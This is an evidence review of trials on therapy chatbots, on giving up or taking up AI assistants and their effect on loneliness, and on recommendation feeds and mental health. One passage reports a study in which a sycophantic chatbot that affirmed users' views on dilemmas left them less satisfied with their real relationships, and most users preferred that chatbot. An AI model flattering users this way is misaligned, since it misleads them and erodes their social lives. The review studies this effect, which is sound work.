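In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to one of three groups for 12 weeks in 2025. One group used Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps and offers daily check-ins and short exercises. Another attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with licensed psychologists, and the third joined a waiting list.

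Kai users finished with GAD-7 anxiety scores about 2.2 points better than students in either of the other groups. Their PHQ-9 depression scores were 2.0 points better than those of students on the waiting list, but no better than those of students in group therapy. Their symptoms of post-traumatic stress were no different from those of the other two groups.

Dolan (2026) points out in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that group therapy lowered anxiety no more than the waiting list did in this trial. Headlines that compared Kai favourably with therapy therefore gave it too much credit, because it beat a treatment that was not working for anxiety. Weekly group sessions may have been a poor fit for these students, who were also living through a period of national stress that Shoshani thinks affected the results.

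Shoshani is the chief psychologist of the company that makes Kai. The trial was registered on 12 May 2025, six weeks after it began, according to its ISRCTN entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025). Early registration matters because it commits researchers to their choice of outcomes before they have seen any data. About 35% of each group had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, so the gains measured then are less certain than those at 12 weeks.

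Students who felt a stronger bond with Kai used it more and improved more. Shoshani and colleagues treat this as a clue to how the chatbot works, and they may be right. But the bond was not randomly assigned, and people who are getting better may warm to whatever they are using.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no chatbot. The 147 participants were adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, one group was assigned nine sessions with ChatMind, another was assigned nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires. Compared with the third group, the ChatMind group improved by 0.47 SD on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, and the ChatGPT group by 0.44 SD. Neither chatbot group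 improved significantly on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

The trial was too small to rule out that a purpose-built therapy chatbot works better than an ordinary assistant. Kuta and colleagues planned it to detect only very large effects, and with about 50 people in each group it would probably have missed a real difference of 0.3 SD. Drop-out also makes the result harder to interpret, because 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. The structured app was perhaps more of a chore. Still, the result fits Torous and Cipriani's suggestion that some people benefit from talking to any chatbot.

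The longest of these trials, reported in *JAMA Network Open*, found no benefit. It enrolled 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received a generative chatbot for maternal health and half received a children's book every month, according to *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026). After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points worse on the GAD-7 and 0.23 points better on the PHQ-9, differences that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the PHQ-9, the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a benefit of 1.05 points to a harm of 0.59. The trial therefore rules out a gain as large as the one Shoshani and colleagues found.

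The chatbot probably did not offer therapy, so this was not a failed trial of therapy. The trial's comparison group and entry criteria closely match those of an earlier pilot with 29 women, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*. Rosie answered questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. The trial's 400 participants were also not chosen for distress. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) puts the share of women with depressive symptoms around childbirth at about one in eight, so most of the participants probably had little room to improve.

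The trial is more directly relevant to the more general hope that convenient access to reliable health information will improve a group's mental health as a side effect. Its results suggest that it does not. People who used the chatbot more also reported more anxiety, but this may be because anxious parents ask more questions.

### What the trials add up to

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The meta-analysis most relevant to current chatbots appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026 and covered 20 randomised trials of generative systems. Yesil (2026) reports its main results in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. Depression improved by 0.21 SD (g = −0.21, negative because symptoms went down). Anxiety improved by 0.14 SD, too little to distinguish from no effect.

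Other reviews included different sets of trials. Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 trials in which only the treated group had a generative chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covered ten trials of CBT chatbots, eight of which used prewritten replies. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered only university students and grouped trials by what the comparison group received. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes an older analysis of 18 trials. The table gives each average benefit in SDs, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative figures mean that the chatbot group did worse.

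| Review | Trials pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 review, reported by Yesil | 20, generative chatbots | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14, generative chatbots | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.59), all symptoms combined | not separate |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10, CBT chatbots, mostly scripted | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 18, earlier chatbots | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |
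| Shao and colleagues, against a waiting list or low-intensity alternative | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| Shao and colleagues, against another chatbot | 2 | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56) |

An effect of 0.21 SD means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen non-user about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The difference between two such scores has a spread of √2, or about 1.41 SD, so an average advantage of 0.21 SD is 0.21 ÷ 1.41 = 0.15 of that spread. For psychotherapy, the figure would be about 59%, using the 0.34 SD that Ormel and Emmelkamp cite from a review without waiting-list trials.

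If half of the people without a chatbot still score above some cut-off when the trial ends, a benefit of 0.21 SD would lower that share to about 42% among chatbot users. About twelve people would have to use the chatbot for one of them to drop below the cut-off because of it. If PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 5 points, the average user improves by about one point, well short of the five points that count as a meaningful change in one patient.

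Even the 0.21 SD estimate is uncertain. When the reviewers used a stricter method, which allows for the difficulty of estimating from only 20 trials how much chatbots differ, the confidence interval widened, ranging from a benefit of 0.46 SD to a harm of 0.04 SD. They judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. They rated their certainty as low or very low on the usual scale for grading medical evidence.

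Drop-out is one source of bias. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and the 40 it does not help give up. If the researchers analyse only the remaining 60, the chatbot will look better than it is. Careful teams, such as Kuta and colleagues, analyse everyone they assigned, but they then have to estimate the missing answers. Shao and colleagues found that many student trials had this problem, and that in nearly all of them, participants rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in.

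The average also hides large differences between trials. Zhang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new chatbot in a new setting would fall. It ran from a harm of 0.85 SD to a benefit of 1.67 SD, so the small average benefit is almost no guide to whether a particular chatbot will help. For anxiety, for example, Yuan and colleagues found no effect, while Shao and colleagues found one of 0.44 SD, partly because of the large Kai trial.

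Comparing the rows cannot establish whether generative chatbots work better than scripted ones, because the trials also differ in participants, length and comparison groups. Shao and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about the technology for this reason. But scripted chatbots had already produced average effects of at least 0.21 SD, the average in the November 2026 review, so that review should have found a larger effect if generative models had greatly improved the results.

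### Why waiting lists inflate the effect

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can't separate the chatbot's effect from other differences between the two groups. People who receive an app also receive attention, a reason to notice their mood, and hope that something is being done. People on the waiting list are promised help later, so some may put off seeing a doctor or changing their habits while they wait, and do worse than if they had never joined the trial. Disappointment at having to wait could also affect how they rate their symptoms.

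The measured effect of a therapy chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that three groups begin with an average PHQ-9 score of 14. After eight weeks, the average is 9 for people using a therapy chatbot, 10 for people chatting with a bot that offers no therapy, and 12 for people on a waiting list. The therapy chatbot's effect would be large in a trial against the waiting list, at three points, but small in a trial against the bot without therapy, at one point.

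The comparison in the table from Shao and colleagues shows the same pattern. Chatbots reduced students' depression by 0.41 SD against a waiting list or a low-intensity alternative, but had no reliable advantage over another chatbot. The second finding comes from two trials that compared MYLO, a scripted program that helps people talk through a problem, with ELIZA, a 1960s design that turns a user's statements back into questions. This evidence is thin, since two small trials of a scripted product cannot show how a modern therapy chatbot would fare, and the wide confidence intervals leave room for a sizeable benefit. Kuta and colleagues' result with ChatGPT fits the same pattern.

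To test whether participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of the women in Mexico what the researchers hoped to find. The app's apparent effect was no larger among these women, so politeness is unlikely to explain the gains. Expectation could still explain them, because people who expect to feel better may actually feel better.

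Jabir et al. (2024), who analysed drop-out in chatbot trials, recommend active controls in place of waiting lists. A fair test of whether CBT works when a machine delivers it would give the comparison group a chatbot that is just as pleasant and available but contains no therapy.

Most people with depression get no adequate treatment, so at the population level the alternative to a chatbot is often nothing. If hope and attention relieve their symptoms, that relief is still a real benefit. Any harm caused by being on a waiting list should not count towards the benefit, though, because people outside a trial are not waiting for anything. The benefit to someone with no other care therefore probably lies between the waiting-list and active-control figures, and nearer the lower one if the effects of novelty and expectation fade.

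### From trial results to a population

An earlier illustration assumed that one in eight users of a chatbot would recover because of it. The Mexican trial came close to that rate, with a 12-point gap in the share of women who had at least moderate depression. If one in eight recovered, the chatbot would have to reach 80% of everyone who is ill to cut the prevalence of an illness from 10% of adults to 9%. The November 2026 review implies a rate of one in twelve, at which even reaching everyone who is ill would not be enough.

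The trials provide the least evidence about reach, because everyone in them volunteered. About 826,000 people saw the advertisements for the Mexican trial, about 31,000 clicked, and 1,964 entered the trial. The team needed only about 2,000 women, so these figures don't measure how many would use such an app if a health service offered it, but they do show how many steps separated the participants from the public. Nearly a third of the participants had seen a psychotherapist in the previous year, which suggests that the trial attracted many women who already knew how to find help. Other trials relied heavily on students, and Zhang and colleagues found few studies of young children or older adults.

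People also stop using the apps. In Mexico, 82% of the women who had access used Mindsurf in the first week, 36% in the eighth week and 10% in the last. The benefit still largely persisted, which weakens critics' argument that mental health apps cannot matter if people abandon them. After three months, the researchers randomly chose which women would keep full access for another three. Those women used the app 39% more than the others but did no better. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that people learn useful habits in the first weeks, such as breathing exercises or a regular bedtime, and can then manage without the app.

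Trial participants have reasons to persist that ordinary users lack. The Mexican women signed a pledge to take part and received $15, and Kuta and colleagues emailed their participants twice a week. Completion rates would probably be lower outside a study, and some people might quit before learning anything.

Trials have also produced conflicting results on whether chatbots replace professional care. Dolan reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. In Mexico, women with the app were 35% more likely than women without it to have attended a therapy session in the previous month, and the increase came from those who began with more distress. The Mexican trial is larger, and attendance is better evidence than intention. But the effect could well vary between countries, because students with a low-cost chatbot in Israel may respond differently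 from distressed women on modest incomes in Mexico.

Hardly any trial lasts long enough to show a change in prevalence. The November 2026 review found little follow-up beyond three months, and depression often returns later than that. Waiting lists are part of the reason, because the comparison ends when people on the list receive the chatbot. The Mexican trial lost its comparison group this way after six months. The maternal trial could run for a full year partly because half of its participants received children's books instead of the chatbot.

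The trials' evidence is weakest on harm. The November 2026 review found that most trials reported little about safety. Angelucci and colleagues did look for people who got worse, and found that severe depression was 27% less common and severe anxiety 14% less common among women with the app. This is reassuring about harms that affect many users, but the researchers could not read the conversations, and a trial of this size would miss a rare harm.

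If none of a trial's users experience a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of users. For the 336 students who used Kai, that is nearly one in 100, and for the roughly 980 Mexican women with early access it is about one in 330. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people. They would also need to include the people most at risk, whom trials tend to exclude. Kuta and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to avoid causing distress. That was sensible, but a chatbot sold to the public does not screen its users this way.

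## Experiments that give people everyday chatbots or take them away

Developers build therapy chatbots to relieve symptoms, but most people who talk to AI use a general-purpose assistant, mainly for work, advice and everyday questions. So many people use these assistants that even a small effect on loneliness could matter. Researchers have studied whether they affect loneliness by giving people a chatbot and by asking existing users to stop.

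### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a deactivation experiment, a design other researchers had used to study Facebook and Instagram. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The control group took a one-day break rather than none so that its members would be less likely to quit or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the team checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

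Over the fortnight, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group. On the three-question loneliness scale, that would be about 0.13 points, or one person in eight moving one answer by one step. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (by 0.18 SD) and more social support (by 0.10 SD). In short daily reports, they reported more social interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over time. Mood, general well-being and hours of work did not change.

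About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The displacement argument usually concerns people who choose a chatbot as a friend, but Zhao and colleagues propose that an assistant can also displace company by answering small questions that would otherwise have started a conversation. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

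However, only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help or contact that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% described little or no change in social life. Another 9.2% credited extra free time or fewer distractions. If free time was the main cause, giving up any absorbing app might have had the same effect. A third group that gave up something else, such as online video, would have shown whether the effect was specific to AI.

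People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. This fits poorly with a simple version of displacement, in which each minute with a chatbot replaces a minute with other people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to AI.

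### How much weight the result can bear

Zhao and colleagues chose a sample of 625 people to reliably detect a difference of 0.30 SD even if a fifth dropped out. They detected an effect a third that size partly because they used all five surveys instead of only the first and last, which averages out some of the noise in people's answers. Their p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, a repeat of the study would find a statistically significant difference only about six times in ten. Significant results from studies with such low power also tend to be overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

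The researchers had registered a plan to compare only the first and last surveys, but they used all five instead. They disclose the change and report that a comparison of the planned kind, reweighted to allow for drop-out, gave estimates of similar size and direction. The new method is therefore unlikely to have created the effect. The check does less to rule out chance, because two surveys give a less precise estimate than five and the main result was only narrowly statistically significant.

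The final survey reached 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the control group, probably because people in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI and those in the control group earned $5.71. If the people who dropped out of the control group had busy social lives, those who remained would look lonelier than the original group, and the two-week break would look better than it was. The bias could equally run the other way. Reweighting corrects for this only if the researchers measured whatever made people leave. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the two-week break had used AI at some point during it, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

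Everyone in the study had also agreed in advance to go without AI for $40 a week. A programmer who depends on it would probably have asked for more, and someone in love with a chatbot might have refused any amount. The result therefore describes people who were fairly willing to give up ChatGPT. The $80 payment is unlikely to explain the fall in loneliness, because participants' mood did not improve. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is unfavorable to its product.

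Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey, and the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The apparent growth from 0.10 SD may be noise, since the margins of error overlap widely and 29% of the original participants were missing by then. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the control group was, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use. If most people had returned to their old AI habits, it is unclear why they remained less lonely. Perhaps they had got used to asking a colleague first. The women in the Mexican trial of Mindsurf similarly kept most of their gains after they had largely stopped using the app.

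### Giving people a chatbot for several weeks

The largest experiment that assigned people to use AI took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget and colleagues wrote their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), before the trial began.

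This result is close to a mirror image of Zhao and colleagues' finding, and the two teams worked independently in different countries. But in a trial of more than 12,000 people, a difference of about 0.05 SD will usually be statistically significant, so although every outcome got worse, none necessarily got much worse. The control group also had no daily task, and talking about their problems every day might lower people's spirits whoever is listening. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone a little less inclined to go out or call a friend.

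The University of British Columbia's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the control group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, although it left students in a less negative mood than journaling did.

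Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel they matter when they can support someone else, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, objects that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The UBC team acknowledges that the students were also surrounded by possible friends. An isolated pensioner is harder to pair with a peer and might gain more from a chatbot.

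In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. However, only 155 people remained at the end, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, which is larger than the effect Zhao and colleagues found.

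After one and two weeks, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the people playing word games, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Chatting may have increased their desire for company without satisfying it. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also believed it had done more for their relationships with friends and family, but they did not score better on social health. Users' answers about whether a chatbot has helped their social life may therefore depend more on how they see the chatbot than on their social life.

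In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The results are easy to misread because only some of them come from these randomised comparisons. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but all nine groups used ChatGPT, so without an AI-free group for comparison, either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

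The differences between the randomised groups were tiny, at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4 for loneliness. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended the study slightly less lonely, and less emotionally dependent on it, than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

Even these are not purely randomised comparisons, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long each person spent with ChatGPT, which the assignment itself had affected. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, against 6.2 minutes for those with the expressive voice. The adjustment therefore matches someone who typed for six minutes a day, unusually long for that group, with a typical user of the expressive voice, and the two may differ in ways that their starting scores do not capture.

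The trial's most worrying finding was that people who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less in touch with other people, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But time spent was not randomised, since participants chose how far to go beyond the required five minutes. The trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonelier, or whether people who were growing lonelier for other reasons, such as a break-up, talked to ChatGPT more.

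### Making a chatbot warmer or more agreeable

Other researchers have compared versions of the same chatbot to see which features matter. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a language model's warmth using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its replies in a chosen direction. Turning it up made the model joke, claim feelings and show a friendly interest in the user, and turning it down made the model cold and formal. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

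Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.05 SD worse to 0.05 SD better). The effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD and could easily be due to chance. Because these margins are narrow, any average difference between a warm and a cold chatbot over a month is probably very small.

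The warm versions did change how people felt about the chatbot. At the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people grew sadder at the thought of the conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. Feeling sad that a study is ending is far from a mental illness, but the pattern could matter if it persisted for years among hundreds of millions of users.

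Kirk and colleagues also had some people discuss personal matters with the AI and others discuss British policy debates. After a month, the personal group had slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 SD. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off, but this comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Still, Fang and colleagues found slightly more loneliness with personal topics, and the French participants also had personal conversations. Discussing one's troubles every day may be a poor use of time, even if it does no direct harm.

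In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) similarly tested the effects of a chatbot's agreement. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none at all. The chatbot groups held 12 conversations over three weeks about dilemmas such as whether to end a friendship. Afterward, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different.

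Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a change in the standard people apply. On this account, friends had not become less understanding, but people now compared them with a chatbot that seemed to understand more easily. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The statistical analysis partly supports the explanation, because the narrower gap accounted for an estimated 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomise the gap, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

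The size of the effect probably depends on the setting. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, and used a second AI step to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Ordinary assistants fall between the two versions, and most requests give them less to agree with. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Letting users choose a style would therefore not solve the problem.

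### Minutes of relief and weeks of use

Some experiments had more encouraging results. De Freitas reviews experiments he ran with colleagues, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. Participants who talked to a companion every day for a week got relief each time, but the relief did not accumulate. Stefano Puntoni, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that the long-term effect still needed research.

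These results are compatible with the French trial, because surveys straight after a conversation measure how lonely people feel at that moment, while surveys after a month measure how lonely they usually feel. Suppose a daily chat makes a man feel 0.5 SD less lonely for an hour. Averaged over his 16 waking hours, that is an improvement of only 0.03 SD. If the chats also make him slightly less likely to phone his sister, his usual loneliness could rise even though he feels better after every chat.

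Novelty widens the difference between the results of short and long studies. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm chatbots improved people's mood in the moment, but the effect shrank over repeated sessions. An experiment with one session therefore measures the effect at its strongest. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies that train models on ratings of single conversations are also judging them when the effect is strongest.

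Short-term relief can also explain why people keep using something that does not help them in the long run. Someone who feels better after every chat has good reason to return and can't easily notice a slow decline in the rest of their life. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month panel that points to this kind of cycle.

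### Why giving and removing AI answer different questions

The experiments differ most in what they compare. The table shows the main comparison in each.

| Experiment | What people did | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Stopped using AI assistants | Stopping for one day | 14 days | Less lonely, by 0.10 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had a daily personal chat with AI | Carrying on as usual | 28 days | Lonelier |
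| UBC | Chatted with a supportive chatbot | Keeping a journal | 14 days | No difference in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika | Playing word games | 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Used a warm chatbot | Using a cold one | 4 weeks | No difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Used a sycophantic chatbot | Using a neutral one | 3 weeks | Less satisfied with social life, by 0.20 SD |
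| De Freitas | Had one chat with a companion | YouTube, a journal or a task-based assistant | One session | Less lonely for a while |

The two experiments in which loneliness rose with AI use compared more AI use with less. When researchers instead compared a chatbot with another solitary activity for weeks, they found no difference in loneliness. This is what one would expect if the harm comes from what AI replaces, because ten minutes an evening on Replika would displace any time with other people just as ten minutes on Wordle would. The evidence comes from only a handful of trials, two of them small, but it suggests that a chatbot's effect on loneliness depends heavily on what its user would otherwise be doing.

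Experiments that give people a chatbot measure its effect on new users, or on existing users who take up a new habit on request. These participants may talk to it for the required five minutes a day without making it part of their lives. Experiments that take AI away measure the effect of losing it on people who had already chosen it and built routines around it. Most of the effect may come from those routines, as Zhao and colleagues' result for long-standing users tentatively suggests. Taking AI away will also become the more practical design as people who have never used AI become harder to find.

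However, taking a chatbot away does not simply reverse the effects of adopting it. If someone has drifted away from friends during two years of using AI, two weeks without it will not restore all those friendships, so a deactivation experiment may understate what AI has done. It may also overstate the effect, because the break is novel and people who know the study is about giving up AI may make an extra effort to go out. A short break also cannot show what people would have done if they had never had an assistant. Some might have asked a friend, while others would have used a search engine without talking to anyone.

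Losing a companion chatbot may at first hurt people who are attached to it. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after Replika's makers removed its erotic role-play feature. After the removal, users wrote with more sadness, and some said their companion had lost its whole personality. Replika users asked to imagine losing their companion expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet more. Reddit posters are self-selected, and the grief people expect may differ from the grief they would feel. Still, a deactivation experiment with such people might well find more distress after two weeks, even if they would have been less lonely after a year.

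If 30% of adults used AI as Zhao and colleagues' participants did, and it made each of them 0.10 SD lonelier, a country's average loneliness would be 0.03 SD higher than without AI. A treatment that reduces symptoms by 0.5 SD and reaches 2% of people would lower average symptoms by 0.01 SD, a third as much. The loneliness estimate leaves out effects on people other than the users. When a participant asked a coworker for advice instead of ChatGPT, the coworker had a conversation too, but the study did not survey coworkers.

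## Experiments and natural experiments on recommended feeds

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the design of their AI break from research on Facebook and Instagram. Recommendation systems were choosing what billions of people saw online years before ChatGPT existed, so if AI can change a population's mental health, it has had the most time to do so through social media. But most research on these platforms measures what happens when people gain or lose a whole platform, including its friends, photographs and messages. Only a few experiments change the recommendation system, which is the AI part, and leave the rest of the platform unchanged.

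### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and often some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the person is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each one. The company gives each action a weight, the system adds up the weighted probabilities, and the post with the highest total appears first.

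Suppose a feed counts a comment ten times as much as a like. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. A stranger's angry post about parking has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45. The angry post ranks higher, although the reader is four times as likely to like the photo. The reader's response then becomes data for the next ranking.

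Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) say in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that platforms rely largely on predictions of this kind. They cite studies in which sensational, moralising and hostile posts drew more engagement than others, and one in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they read the political posts the system had recommended.

A feed that holds attention well could lower mood by taking time from sleep. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, cite research linking heavy use to later bedtimes, shorter sleep and more distress, but they call the evidence largely correlational and the links often weak.

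Social comparison is another possibility. People tend to post their better moments, and a system that favours popular posts selects the best of those, so a teenager may end up comparing an ordinary day with the most flattering moments of several hundred other people. Some of this would happen even in an unranked feed.

The worry most specific to ranking is that it can keep showing a user the same kind of video. If a boy who feels low watches a video about hopelessness to the end, the model raises its estimate that he will watch another. After a few evenings, such videos may fill much of his feed, though he never searched for one. If this happens to only a few users, studies that measure only average effects could easily miss it.

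### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook began in 2004 and reached American colleges in stages before it opened to the general public in 2006, according to the American Economic Association's *How did the rollout of Facebook affect the mental health of college students?* Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) treated the staggered launch as a natural experiment, using a method called difference-in-differences. If, for example, depression rose from 20% to 23% of students at colleges that had just received Facebook, and from 20% to 21% over the same period at colleges still waiting for it, the method would attribute the extra two points to Facebook. This assumes that both groups of colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

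Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and more of them said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder. These are proportional increases, so a depression rate of 20% at a college would rise to nearly 22%. Braghieri and colleagues think unfavourable social comparison is the likely cause.

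This study's great advantage is that it compares whole colleges, so it captures any harm to students who never joined but whose friends all did. But Facebook had no news feed in those years, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Students looked up each other's profiles, and no recommendation system put posts in front of them. The most persuasive evidence that a social platform harmed a population's mental health therefore comes from a platform without the AI that people now worry about.

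### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Gentzkow and two co-authors, reports the best-known early deactivation experiment. The researchers paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and those who left scored about 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being. People who had felt worse at the start benefited more. About 1.9 million people saw the study's advertisements, and the researchers randomised 2,897 of them.

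The 2025 study was far larger, covering 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Meta, which owns both platforms, deactivated the accounts itself, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants to report whether they had stayed off. Before and after, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

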